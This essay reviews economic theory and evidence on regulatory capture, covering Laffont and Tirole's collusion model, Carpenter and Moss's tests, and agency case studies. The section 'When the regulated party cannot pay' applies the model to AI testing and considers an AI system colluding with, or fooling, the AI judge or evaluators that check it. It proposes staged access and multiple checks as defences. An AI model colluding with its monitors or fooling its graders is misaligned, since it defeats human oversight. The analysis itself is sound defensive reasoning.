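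If the public can do without the product, Congress can remove the stake altogether by refusing to deal with a high-cost firm. A low-cost firm then can't get a generous contract by pretending its costs are high, so it gains nothing from the agency's silence. The drawback is that the public goes without the product whenever the firm's costs really are high.

Uniform prices can have the same effect. Suppose that one of two groups of customers is slightly cheaper to serve, and that only the firm and its customers know which. The expensive group would pay the firm to switch the labels. If the cost difference is small enough, Congress does best to charge everyone the same price, so nobody gains from the lie, although the cheaper group then subsidizes the other. Laffont and Tirole suggested that this might apply to coal shippers who depended on a single railroad and had fought successfully against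 unrestrained price discrimination. (Since Congress has only the firm's word in this case, the argument against ever allowing bribes breaks down. It may be best to let the cheaper group pay the firm to tell the truth.)

### Which groups have power

An agency in this model can hide evidence but cannot invent it, so a group gains from buying its silence only if the group wants Congress to stay ignorant. Laffont and Tirole illustrate this with environmentalists who live near a polluting plant. If pollution rises with output, they want less output. When the agency gives Congress proof that the plant has high costs, Congress can safely demand more effort from the plant's managers, which lowers the unit cost and raises output and pollution. The environmentalists would therefore pay the agency to hide the proof.

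Now suppose that output is fixed and the plant can install equipment to clean its emissions. The same environmentalists want as much cleaning as possible, and Congress will order more of it when it knows the equipment's true cost, so they have no reason to pay the agency for silence. Laffont and Tirole say a group has power when the possibility of a bribe forces Congress to change its policy. By that definition, the environmentalists have no power here, and neither do consumers who want high output. The agency can't extract money from consumers by threatening to hide evidence, because Congress already pays it more for reporting.

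In the first case the environmentalists also end up helping the firm. Congress makes the agency's silence less valuable to them by narrowing the gap between what the plant produces with proof and without it, which means raising output when the agency finds nothing. Cutting the cost of each unit matters more when there are more units to make, so Congress asks the high-cost firm for more effort, and this raises the low-cost firm's rent. In Becker's theory one group's pressure tends to check another's, but here the two add up. If Congress can do without the plant, though, a strong environmental lobby may lead it to deal only with a low-cost firm, in which case the rent disappears.

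These results depend heavily on what the agency can do. If it could exaggerate a danger or fabricate a cost estimate, groups that wanted stricter rules would also have a reason to collude with it.

### Forged evidence, broken promises and dishonest legislators

The model's most convenient assumption is probably that evidence cannot be forged. A reward of 4 for proof of low costs is safe only if the agency cannot fabricate the proof. *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?* adds the condition that a monitor must lose more for a false accusation than it gains for a true one. Someone who is also trustworthy must then find out which accusations are false. Much of what regulators report, such as how cheaply a firm could have done the work, is also a matter of judgment and closer to soft information.

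Laffont and Tirole also treat the chance of finding evidence as fixed, as if the agency's budget determined it. But a firm might prefer to pay the agency not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to cover such payments. They found that the principal can ignore the problem if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Their result does not give that assurance when supervision is slow and expensive, as it often is for complicated products.

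Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency and the firm can sign a binding side contract, although no court would enforce one. In practice, an official who buries a report in return for a favor five years later has to trust the firm to keep its promise. Tirole thought that long relationships made such promises easier to keep, and that this might be why organizations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. One rough way to allow for broken promises in the model is to raise the transfer cost. If the official discounts the firm's offer so heavily that λf is 3, a stake of 8 requires a reward of only 2.

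Laffont and Tirole also assume that Congress knows the numbers in the bargain it is trying to prevent. If Congress believes the stake is 6 when it is really 8, it will set the reward at 3, and the firm can offer up to 4. The risk of such errors is a reason to keep stakes small that does not arise in their model.

They admitted that assuming an honest Congress was "clearly an oversimplification". *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1989), a companion paper on regulatory institutions, points out that an honest principal would never benefit from limits on its powers, yet such limits are common. American law, for example, forbade the agencies regulating electricity and telecommunications to pay money to the firms. In the paper's model, the official in charge may side with the firm, and consumers can look for hard evidence and take it to court. The paper compares an official who may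 pay the firm with one who may only set its prices. An honest official would do better with the wider powers. If the official may be dishonest, which rule is better depends on how much the firm and the official could gain by colluding under each rule, and on how much reason each rule gives consumers to investigate.

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the three-level model alongside others, including models in which pressure groups coerce regulators or try to persuade them with information. Neither coercion nor persuasion requires the official to accept anything.

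### When the regulated party cannot pay

The condition applies directly to AI companies, because they can pay outside evaluators. Suppose releasing a system on schedule is worth $50 million to a company, and one evaluator's report can stop the release. With a transfer cost of 1, the evaluator would have to be $25 million better off for reporting a serious fault than for keeping quiet. It is hard to imagine who would fund such a bonus, and the evaluator would have a strong incentive to report faults that weren't there. If the report could only delay one feature worth $2 million, the figure would be $1 million, and the evaluator's concern for its reputation might be enough.

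An AI system that has nothing to give its testers corresponds to the case where the transfer cost rises without limit. The reward that Congress needs to offer then falls to zero, the flat wage works again, and the extra loss from bribery disappears. In this case, the model gives no reason to fear a secret bargain between the system and its testers.

Even when Congress trusts the agency completely, it still has a reason to keep the stake small, because an honest agency sometimes finds nothing and the firm profits from that too. This is why the loss in the column for an honest agency is lowest at an effort of 5, not 6. People and programs that check AI systems also miss things. If a single test decides whether a system may use all of a company's bank accounts, one missed fault exposes all of them. If the company opens the accounts one at a time and tests again before each step, the same miss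 exposes fewer accounts. In approval training, if several different checks share the marking, a wrong answer that fools one AI judge does not earn full marks unless the other checks make the same mistake.

Shrinking the stake has drawbacks here as well, because sound systems wait longer for access and a correct verdict from any one judge has less effect on training. The analogy is also looser than the arithmetic suggests. Laffont and Tirole derived their result for a firm that knows its own technology and chooses whatever pays it most, and an AI system under test may do neither. The case for limiting the damage from a missed fault doesn't depend on those assumptions, but it is a more modest claim than theirs.

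*Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026), which models researchers who evaluate one another, suggests that collusion without payment may also be easier to stop. If the parties can communicate but cannot pay each other, the principal might only need to penalize an evaluator whose judgments follow the evaluated party's information too closely. The paper offers this as a direction for later work and does not prove it. An AI company could retrain or replace a judge that agreed suspiciously often with the system it graded, but it would first have to rule out other explanations for the agreement, such as good answers or errors that both models had learned from the same data.

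## What counts as evidence of capture

A regulator that keeps agreeing with the firms it oversees is hard to assess for the same reason as an AI judge that keeps agreeing with the system it grades. The firms may have influenced the regulator, or they may have been right. George Stigler didn't worry much about the difference. In a later note on his theory, he advised researchers to infer a law's real purpose from its effects, because the announced purpose might have little to do with its effects. The economist Roger Noll objected that every regulation benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some.

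Carpenter (2014) complains in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that the standards of evidence have stayed low. Several generations of researchers have shown that regulators' decisions tended to match what the industry wanted, but few could rule out other explanations, such as the public wanting the same thing.

### Three tests

Carpenter and Moss expect anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

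1. Set out a model of the public interest that a critic could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that public interest and toward what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended this move and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Suppose a state cuts boiler inspections from two a year to one, as boiler owners had hoped. Someone who suspects capture might argue that the second inspection served the public because it prevented accidents that would have cost more than the inspection did. Others could check this claim against accident records, so it is a proper model of the public interest, and by that model the cut made policy worse for the public. The accuser still needs evidence that the owners worked for the cut, such as letters to the agency or a draft rule that changed after a meeting. If the legislature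 had halved every agency's budget that year, the letters would explain very little of the cut in inspections.

Evidence of a motive is not enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a murder case in which neighbors heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The police would be right to question the son, but no jury should convict him because of the argument. Carpenter and Moss also don't ask for the certainty of a laboratory experiment, which regulation hardly ever allows. A researcher who can pass only two of the tests may still have found something worth reporting, but should be careful about what it establishes.

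### How much harm, and in which direction

Suppose a rule free of undue influence would give the public a net benefit of 100 compared with having no rule. If the industry's influence lowers the net benefit to 40, the rule is weakly captured. The public has lost 60, but it would lose another 40 if the government abolished the rule. If the net benefit falls to −20, the rule is strongly captured, and the public would be better off without it.

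Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their book, put this into symbols. Let B be the benefits of a rule, K its costs, C the loss due to capture, and η the smallest net benefit that would make a rule worth having. Capture is strong when

B − K − C < η.

With benefits of 150, costs of 50 and η at zero, capture becomes strong once C exceeds 100. The size of C alone doesn't determine the answer. A rule worth 10 that loses 20 is strongly captured, although the industry has changed little. A rule worth 1,000 that loses 600 is only weakly captured, although the industry has got a great deal. (Carpenter has also used the words differently. In an article on ProMarket, he calls capture strong when the industry effectively writes and carries out the policy, which measures its control and not the harm.)

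Capture also varies in direction. Stigler and the writers before him mostly worried about entry-barrier capture, in which regulation protects existing firms from newcomers. Corrosive capture makes rules or enforcement weaker than the law or the public interest requires. Agencies can also weaken regulation by claiming authority over a subject and then not regulating it. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised, and Carpenter and Moss regard such rulings as a possible sign of corrosive capture. Either kind of capture can be weak or strong, as these invented cases illustrate.

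| | Entry-barrier capture | Corrosive capture |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (+40) | A licensing exam keeps out dangerous doctors and also some good ones | Inspectors overlook some faults but still prevent many accidents |
| Strong (−20) | The exam keeps out nearly everyone, and patients lose more in fees than they gain in safety | Inspections cost 20 and prevent nothing |

In both of the strong cases, abolishing the rule gains the public 20. For the licensing exam, this may be most of the possible gain, because the exam itself caused the harm. For the inspections, it is a small part, because the accidents that led to the rule are still happening. A working inspectorate would be worth 100, so replacing the old one would gain 120, less the cost of the change. This is why Carpenter and Moss say that strong corrosive capture may call for replacing regulation instead of removing it. Removal would also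 give the firms the rest of what they wanted.

Their definition of strong capture is inconsistent. In the introduction, they also call capture strong if the public would be better served by a complete replacement of the policy and agency. Read literally, this would include the rule worth 40, because a clean replacement would be worth 100. In the final chapter, they reserve the term for regulation that does net harm, which is the more useful definition.

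### Why a neutral regulator can favor large firms

Researchers have often treated regulation that favors large, established firms as a sign of capture. But the model in *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004), which is based on drug approval, suggests that such firms would do better even if all firms were equally good and none had any political influence.

In the model, each drug has a danger μ, the number of people it will harm over a given period. The regulator can't observe μ directly. It watches clinical trials, in which the harm seen by time t is

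X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where z(t) is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. As the trials go on, the noise matters less and the estimate of μ improves. The regulator cares about its reputation for keeping the public safe. It treats approval as irreversible, because recalling a harmful drug would not repair that reputation. But patients and firms are pressing for a decision, so approval also brings a political payoff, A.

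If the regulator knew μ, it would approve any drug with μ below δA, where δ is the rate at which it discounts the future. Since it doesn't know μ, it sets the threshold for its estimate below δA, and the more uncertain it is, the lower the threshold. The regulator in the model is indifferent to risk, but it gains from waiting because more data might change its mind.

Large firms benefit from this because the regulator knows them better. Part of a drug's danger depends on how careful its maker is, which the regulator learns from the maker's earlier drugs. Suppose the danger of drugs from the same firm has a variance of 1, and differences between firms add another 1. The regulator's uncertainty about a new drug then starts at a variance of 2 if it doesn't know the firm, and 1 if it knows the firm perfectly. Among drugs that eventually win approval, those from the familiar firm are approved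 sooner on average. This can be true even if the regulator has learned that the firm is somewhat less safe than average.

Carpenter also found that the first firm with a drug for a disease has an advantage, which he suggests is often large. Suppose that 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug would cure 60 percent of them. Approving it satisfies 60,000 people. A second drug that would cure 90 percent then satisfies only 36,000 of the remaining 40,000, because in the model people who already have a treatment stop pressing for another. The regulator is therefore in less of a hurry to approve the second drug, even though it is better.

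A much simpler illustration, which is not part of Carpenter's model, shows how fair treatment can look like favoritism. A regulator begins with no opinion about how often a firm's products are safe, so it considers every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is called a uniform prior. After seeing s safe products out of n, its average estimate of the rate (the posterior mean) is

(s + 1)/(n + 2).

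It admits any firm whose estimate is at least 0.8.

| Firm | Safe products | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established firm | 18 of 20 | 0.86 | Pass |
| Newcomer | 2 of 2 | 0.75 | Fail |
| Newcomer with one more safe product | 3 of 3 | 0.80 | Pass |

The regulator fails the newcomer, which has a perfect record, and passes the established firm, which has two unsafe products, even though it uses the same formula and threshold for both. A government that licensed AI systems could make the same decisions about a start-up and an established AI company.

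The regulator would be showing favoritism if it admitted an established firm with 15 safe products out of 20, an estimate of 0.73, and turned away the newcomer at 0.75. But equal treatment doesn't rule out capture. Perhaps a threshold of 0.7 would have served the public well enough, and the established firms lobbied for 0.8 because they knew newcomers would fail it. The decisions in the table would be the same, so we would need to know how the regulator chose 0.8 to tell whether it had been captured.

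Carpenter's model doesn't show that the US Food and Drug Administration, or any other agency, is neutral either. He found that political influence, where firms have it, adds to the advantage of arriving first, so a firm could benefit from both. The model also takes the supply of new drugs as given, whereas a real firm might hold back a drug it expected to fail. Carpenter argues that this would not remove the regulator's uncertainty, because if firms submitted only good drugs, the regulator would stop checking carefully, and then firms would start submitting bad ones.

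### The Civil Aeronautics Board

According to Carpenter and Moss, the Civil Aeronautics Board's control over which airlines could fly probably comes closest of any American case to passing all three tests.

Economists can easily supply a model of the public interest for this case. Wallach describes a consensus that the public benefited when the government dismantled the Board's restrictions and air travel became available to many more people. It is less clear what elected majorities wanted, which is the other measure. If Congress meant to create a protected industry in 1938, the Board was doing as it was told, and the accusation of capture should be directed at Congress.

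The Board's policy suited the existing airlines, since it admitted no new major carrier for more than thirty years. Carpenter speculates that a transportation regulator might approve the first route from Chicago to Peoria faster than the second, just as the first drug for a disease is approved sooner than later ones. A neutral regulator might therefore delay some newcomers, but this is a poor explanation for why the Board turned them all away.

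The evidence of intent and action is the weakest part of the case. At Senate hearings in 1975, Donald Baker of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division blamed the Board's wide discretion and how the Board had used it. He added that regulatory agencies had generally been heavily influenced by the people they regulated. This was his opinion about agencies in general, and it doesn't identify anything an airline did. Carpenter and Moss conclude that proof of the industry's part in the policy "remains elusive".

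The way the restrictions ended is also hard to reconcile with capture. Wallach draws on Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk's *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), which found that the leaders of the commissions under attack came to accept the criticism and began the reforms themselves. The industries put up little resistance, which is odd if the airlines controlled the Board. The airlines may have had control and lost it, or Board members may have sincerely believed in restricting competition until economists changed their minds.

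### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service leased federal seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the proceeds and regulated the drilling. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed eleven workers, and the well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. *Captured by Disaster?* (Carrigan, 2014) admits that at first glance the agency looks like perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history, which would be corrosive capture. The accusations went well beyond gifts and bribes. *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster* (Honigsberg, 2011) says the agency issued deepwater permits in violation of its own regulations, granted hundreds of exemptions and let companies draft rules that suited them. *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2017)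 blames the industry's long exploitation of a weak agency, but also cites the national commission on the spill, which called "failure of industry management" the root cause.

In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan argues that the agency favored drilling largely because Congress, presidents and the public wanted it to. He cites an April 1990 Gallup poll in which people who put environmental protection ahead of economic growth outnumbered those who put growth first by nearly four to one. By early 2010, growth led by 15 percentage points. He also notes that every law on drilling that Congress passed from 1995 through 2009 focused mainly on encouraging offshore exploration or collecting more revenue. One, passed in 2006, required the agency to try to lease 8.3 million acres within a year, most of which had previously been off limits.

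Congress also paid less attention to safety. From 1982 to 1995, agency staff testified at 22 hearings that dealt substantially with offshore regulation. Over the next fourteen years, only one hearing dealt seriously with regulation, and it was mostly about drilling on land. If the public interest is what elected majorities repeatedly choose, the general push to drill did not depart from it.

Adding up costs and benefits gives a similar result if we use only what people knew at the time. In the 35 years before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, operations in federal waters had spilled about 121,000 barrels. The Deepwater Horizon well released roughly forty times as much in three months. An honest analyst in 2009 could have concluded from the earlier record that light regulation was good enough.

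The gifts are also weaker evidence than they appear. The worst misconduct that the Interior Department's inspector general reported in 2008 was in a program that accepted royalties in oil and gas instead of cash. The program had about 50 employees in an agency of roughly 1,600. Nine of the nineteen people accused had taken gifts, and two had had sexual relationships with industry contacts. *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), which covers a seminar Carrigan gave, reports that the revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado, while the regulators were mostly near the Gulf. Gifts to the revenue staff therefore do not explain why a well off Louisiana was badly supervised.

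But Carrigan's argument has gaps. He says only that the misconduct was largely in the revenue unit, and Carpenter and Moss cite a New York Times report of an investigation that found fraternizing and drugs at the agency's Louisiana office. The polls don't answer Honigsberg either, because people who support more drilling may not support permits that broke the agency's own rules. And if Congress pushed the agency toward drilling, we still have to ask whether the industry influenced Congress. *Why Agencies Fail*, a blog post about the spill, says that members of Congress from the Gulf region expected quick permits. Those members had their own reasons to please the oil industry, which may have captured the law rather than the agency.

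On this evidence, capture does not explain the agency's general enthusiasm for drilling. It may still explain particular permits and exemptions, if someone can show that companies obtained them through improper influence and that this harmed the public.

The diagnosis matters because the government acted on one a month after the explosion, when the Interior Department split up the agency on the theory that collecting revenue had conflicted with regulating safety. Moss and Carpenter mention the split as an example of starting over, the remedy for strong corrosive capture. Carrigan found that it had little effect on how the staff worked together. The two functions were already in separate units, which had made it difficult for the agency's offices to share data on oil and gas production. By March 2011 the Gallup margin in favor of growth was 18 points, slightly wider than before the spill.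 If the pressure to drill came from voters and Congress, the new agencies would face it too.

### How high to set the bar

Wallach doubts that any case could pass all three tests without controversy. Carpenter and Moss expect accusers to state and defend a view of the public interest, which most don't do, but they don't expect people to agree about it. In his ProMarket article, Carpenter suggests using statutes as a benchmark, since Congress has passed them, a president has signed them and the courts have upheld any that were challenged. This method is practical because courts already compare agencies' decisions with the law, but it can't detect an industry's capture of the statute itself.

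In Laffont and Tirole's model, an agency bribed to hide its findings would send the same report as an honest one that had found nothing. The intent test therefore depends on the evidence that the parties have most reason to destroy, and it will catch careless firms more easily than careful ones. Some influence may also involve no plan, as when regulators gradually come to see the world as the industry does. Carpenter and Moss count this as capture only if firms set out to achieve it.

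Their main reply, that false accusations are far more common than missed cases, rests on examples, not a count. A count would be hard to make because it would miss successful secret deals. The harm from each mistake also matters. If the government wrongly diagnoses strong capture and abolishes the rule worth 40, the public loses 40. If it overlooks the rule worth −20, the public loses 20 compared with no rule, or 120 compared with one that works. It seems sensible to require strong proof before abolishing an agency and much less before adopting a small precaution, such as giving consumers a representative when the agency writes its rules. Carpenter and Moss intend their tests mainly for scholars, and accept that citizens and policymakers will nearly always have to act on inconclusive evidence.

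Even scholars find these tests difficult, and Wallach complains that several contributors to the editors' own book don't meet them. One chapter describes how the Food and Drug Administration tried in the 1990s to regulate tobacco under its existing powers. In Wallach's reading, the chapter treats opposition to the attempt as the work of a captured system. But every former chief counsel of the agency had opposed it, and critics could reasonably fear that the law would force the agency to ban tobacco because no one could show that it was safe.

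Wallach suspects that people keep using the word "capture" because it lets them dismiss opponents as tools of the industry without showing that the policies those opponents support are bad. Posner would retire the word for another reason, which is that firms now mostly try to weaken regulation instead of taking control of it to use against competitors. Moss and Carpenter agree about this change but would rather widen the definition. Carpenter has also proposed official criteria for measuring capture, perhaps even an index, and thinks inspectors general could help investigate it. Wallach finds it hard to imagine what an inspector general for capture would do, and would rather critics judged policies on their merits.

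Wallach's advice would have been enough for the Civil Aeronautics Board. Keeping out new airlines was bad for passengers whether the existing airlines had arranged it or the Board had been mistaken, and ending the restrictions was the right remedy either way. The advice would have been less helpful for the Minerals Management Service. The failure of offshore safety regulation was obvious after April 2010, but the remedy depended on whether the pressure to go easy on drilling had come from the companies, Congress or voters.

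## How often capture has been found

Nobody has a reliable figure for how common capture is, because a single case is so hard to prove. Posner complained in 1974 that research on the subject had not been systematic. In his 2006 review, Dal Bó called the evidence on capture's causes and consequences "scarce". Moss and Carpenter still thought this broadly correct in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the last chapter of their book.

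### Why there is no reliable rate

Researchers study scandals more often than they study agencies that quietly do their jobs. Suppose industries have captured 10 agencies out of 100, and scholars write about 8 of those and 12 of the other 90. Captured agencies would then make up 40 percent of the agencies studied, four times their true share. Secrecy biases the count the other way, because researchers can't count deals that stay hidden. Nobody knows how large either error is, so we can't assume they cancel out.

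It is also unclear what to count. Lancieri and colleagues put the number of US federal agencies at 117 in 2019, but each agency makes many decisions. Imagine 100 agencies that each issue 30 rules a year. If three of them bend every rule toward industry, the problem affects 3 percent of agencies and 3 percent of rules. If every agency bends one rule, it affects 100 percent of agencies but still only about 3 percent of rules. (Under the Carpenter and Moss definition, the share of captured agencies might then be zero, since one bent rule is not a consistent or repeated diversion.) Carrigan and Coglianese point out that an agency might also resist industry when writing a standard but give way when enforcing it, or the reverse. If an industry persuades an agency not to propose a rule, that decision won't appear in any list of rules.

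Even very large samples involve such choices. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) covers 36 rulemakings at the US Environmental Protection Agency and 70,075 public comments on them. To measure how the agency responded, it matches comments to particular obligations in the rules, leaving out very short comments and those whose text is too unlike any obligation. Some filter is necessary, but this one may remove comments that object to a whole rule rather than to any one part of it.

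Counting accusations would be an unreliable way to measure how often capture occurs. Yackee (2022), in *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, studied 41 regulations and guidance documents from the Food and Drug Administration. She gave interest groups a common definition of capture and asked whether it fit the process they had taken part in. Groups in the same rulemaking disagreed, and those that had failed to get what they wanted were more likely to call it captured.

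### The electricity study and its error

Stigler and Friedland's *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962) first made economists doubt whether regulation worked, but it contained a serious mistake. The study compared electricity prices across American states in the early 1920s, when about a third of the states did not yet regulate them. After allowing for differences in income, urban population, fuel prices and hydroelectric power, it found that prices in regulated and unregulated states differed by less than 5 percent, and the difference was statistically weak.

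Peltzman later reran the main calculations on the original data, which Friedland gave him. As he explains in Chicago Booth Review's *How George Stigler Changed the Analysis of Regulation* (1993), the variable that marked a state as regulated was coded 10 instead of 1. The calculation also used common logarithms instead of natural ones. If regulation really lowers prices by a quarter, the natural logarithm of the price falls by 0.288, but the common logarithm falls by only 0.125. Coding regulated states as 10 and the rest as 0 divides this by ten, so the estimate is −0.0125. A reader unaware of the errors would take that for a price cut of about 1 percent.

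After fixing the mistakes in Stigler and Friedland's work, Peltzman found that regulation lowered the price by about a fourth and raised output by more than half. The correction did not make the result more certain, because the mistakes had shrunk the estimate and its margin of error together. The data were compatible with a large benefit to consumers or with none. Stigler and Friedland therefore had poor grounds for thinking that regulation did nothing, but the corrected figures are not firm proof that it worked.

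Cause and effect are also in some doubt. Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation* describes a study by Knittel (2006), who found that states adopted regulation earlier if they had low electricity prices, too little generating capacity or few homes with electricity. If low prices led states to regulate, regulated states would have had lower prices even if their commissions achieved nothing. The findings about capacity and homes without electricity suggest that states may have wanted to encourage investment, which could have benefited both the companies and their customers.

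A price cut of a quarter would also not show that the commissions had done all they could for the public. In the earlier example of Peltzman's theory, a monopolist charges 60 for something that costs 20 to make, so a cut of a quarter would bring the price to 45. A politician who cared nearly twice as much about a dollar of profit as about a dollar to consumers would choose about the same price. Weak capture would look like this, with consumers much better off than under no regulation but still paying far more than the competitive price.

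The original result was influential before anyone corrected it. In a 1972 survey of the studies that followed it, Jordan found that regulation raised prices where firms would otherwise have competed, as in transportation, and made little difference where the industry was a monopoly anyway, as in electricity. He concluded that regulators protected producers in both cases. The corrected figure casts doubt on the electricity finding but not the transportation one. Peltzman adds that later work has superseded the 1962 results, so neither version should carry much weight today.

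Stigler's 1971 tests, on truck weights and occupational licenses, also show little about how often capture occurs. Carrigan and Coglianese note that he never offered evidence that it happened regularly. They think only one of the two kinds of rule he examined gave his theory more than mixed support. In *Capturing Regulatory Reality* (2016), a later version of their essay, they write that Stigler suggested "nearly an iron law of business control" and that no such law exists.

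### Elected and appointed regulators

A more promising approach is to compare regulators who face different incentives. In *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, Besley and Coate (2003) did this for utility regulators, whom some American states elect and others appoint. When a governor appoints the regulators, a voter who dislikes her electricity bill has to weigh it against the governor's record on schools, taxes and crime. Few people will change their vote over electricity, so the governor can please the utilities without losing many votes. A candidate for utility regulator runs on that issue alone, so the way to win is to side with consumers. Besley and Coate followed the states over time and found that those with elected regulators had policies more favorable to consumers.

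This suggests that appointed regulators give utilities something that voters would not. It doesn't show how many appointed regulators the utilities have captured, or whether elected regulators serve the public interest better. An elected regulator might keep prices so low that utilities don't build new power stations. States also chose their own systems, and those that chose elections may have differed in other ways that affected prices.

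### Comments on proposed rules

Before a US federal agency issues a rule, it must usually publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them. The proposal, the comments and the final rule are all public, so researchers can check who asked for what and whether the agency changed the rule.

The early studies, including Golden (1998), found little evidence that businesses gained disproportionate influence by taking part in rulemaking, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). But Yackee and Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and found that, among commenters, only businesses influenced the final rules, and that their influence grew with their share of the comments. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), a related study of 40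 rules and 1,444 comments, found that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups but attention from the president did not.

Firms can also lobby at the White House, where the Office of Management and Budget reviews many rules before agencies issue them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review and found that rules were more likely to change there when interest groups had lobbied. They expected lobbying to work best when the groups agreed with one another. Maraam Dwidar's research, as summarized by Grossmann in *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, suggests something similar at the comment stage, where agencies do change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of very different organizations. An agency that mostly served one industry would have little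 reason to care how broad a coalition was.

Tran and colleagues report that, in a more recent study, Love analyzed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love attributes this to agencies preparing to defend the rules in court. Treating every citation as a sign of influence would therefore exaggerate the influence of those groups. The remaining third is not a capture rate either, since an agency may change a rule because a comment was right.

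Comment studies can also miss influence. A firm that likes a proposed rule will ask the agency not to change it. If the agency leaves the rule as it is, a study that measures influence by changes to the rule will detect none. But the firm may like the proposal because its lobbyists talked to the agency while officials were drafting it.

### Three cases from one book

*Preventing Regulatory Capture*, edited by Carpenter and Moss, examines a few agencies closely. In it, David Moss and Jonathan Decker study the Federal Radio Commission's refusal in 1927 to let broadcasters use more of the radio spectrum. Historians commonly blamed the existing stations, which would have gained from keeping competitors off the air. Moss and Carpenter describe the evidence for this as "essentially zero". Moss and Decker found no sign that the stations had tried to exert improper influence, and the stations had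 little need to. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, supported the decision because it kept costs down and protected the quality of existing broadcasts.

The evidence on coal mines is more mixed. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied how the Mine Safety and Health Administration responded to mining accidents. They found that political appointees measurably affected what the agency did, beyond the industry's influence, and that public attention to mine safety also mattered. So the industry had some influence, but it had to compete with others.

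The third case is Susan Yackee's study of transportation rules, which is open to Wallach's objection that the industry might simply have had the better arguments.

| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stigler and Friedland, as Peltzman corrected it | US states in the early 1920s | Compared electricity prices with and without regulation | Prices about a quarter lower with regulation, but statistically weak |
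| Besley and Coate | US states over several years | Compared elected and appointed utility regulators | Elected regulators favored consumers more |
| Golden and other early studies | Comments on federal rules | Compared comments with agencies' decisions | Little evidence of disproportionate business influence |
| Yackee and Yackee | Over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments, 1994–2001 | Compared comments with final rules | Businesses had influence and others did not |
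| Haeder and Yackee | Over 1,500 rules under White House review | Compared lobbying with changes to rules | More change where groups had lobbied |
| Love | 854 rules, 2017–2023 | Compared agencies' citations to comments with changes in the text | No binding change for about two-thirds of citations |
| Moss and Decker | One decision on radio in 1927 | Historical records | Essentially no evidence of capture |
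| Gordon and Hafer | Responses to mining accidents | Statistical analysis of enforcement | Political appointees mattered as well as industry |
| Susan Yackee | Transportation rules, 2002–2005 | Compared industry participation with results | Inferred capture, but the merits could explain it |

None of these studies weighs a rule's benefits against its costs and the damage from industry influence, so none can show whether capture was weak or strong.

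### The deregulation of airlines and trucking

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States dismantled much of the regulation that Stigler had written about, including the controls on airlines and trucking. Carrigan and Coglianese say this was hard to reconcile with Stigler's emphasis on regulation as a barrier to entry, and cite Derthick and Quirk's *The Politics of Deregulation* among works that make this point. Truckers and their union, the Teamsters, had lobbied hard in 1971 to keep the trucking rules. If the industry had obtained those rules and still wanted them, it should have been able to keep them.

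Peltzman replied in his 1989 article that regulation can use up the profits that made it worth having. Airlines that could not compete on price, for example, competed by offering more flights on emptier planes, which raised their costs. In the earlier example, a politician who gives profit a weight of 2 sets a price of 46.7 and gets support worth 1,422 from consumers and 2,844 from the firm, or about 4,267 in all. Competition would give her only 3,200. If waste under regulation pushes the cost of a unit from 20 to 40, her best price becomes 60, consumer surplus and profit are 800 each, and her support falls to 2,400. She then does better to deregulate if competition would bring the cost back to 20.

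This argument fits the railroads, whose gains from regulation had disappeared by 1970, much better than it fits trucking. By Peltzman's own account in Lancieri and colleagues, truckers and their unionized workers were by then the main beneficiaries of the rules. He also recalls that neither the railroads nor the shippers, who stood to gain from more competition, were actively lobbying for change. He later argued that firms and officials had spent years learning to work with the existing system, so they all preferred it until inflation and the cost of bankrupt railroads made it impossible to defend. He admits that economists still have no good theory of why regulation begins and ends.

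Economists' own research may have been part of the reason. Susan Dudley, another contributor to the same collection, says that think tanks promoted Stigler's ideas and policymakers followed. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on what airline and trucking regulation cost consumers. Flights within a state, which the Civil Aeronautics Board did not regulate, had been much cheaper per mile than flights between states. *Regulatory Reform Results and Challenges* agrees that such research, which showed regulation creating market power in industries that could have been competitive, made a strong case for reform. Stigler thought that policy followed votes and money, but Congress may have acted partly because economists, including him, had persuaded people that the policy was bad.

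### Two readings of the record

Economists have mostly sided with Stigler. *George Stigler's theory of economic regulation at 50*, the introduction to a special issue of Public Choice, calls his theory the dominant one in economics on the causes and consequences of regulation. Supporters of the theory can point to the studies of transportation prices and to Yackee and Yackee's results on business comments. In the Lancieri collection, Anat Admati also cites a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who found that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent effects on US policy while average citizens had little or none. But Peltzman now defends only a milder version of the theory, in which the industry always gets a hearing and everyone else has to organize to get one.

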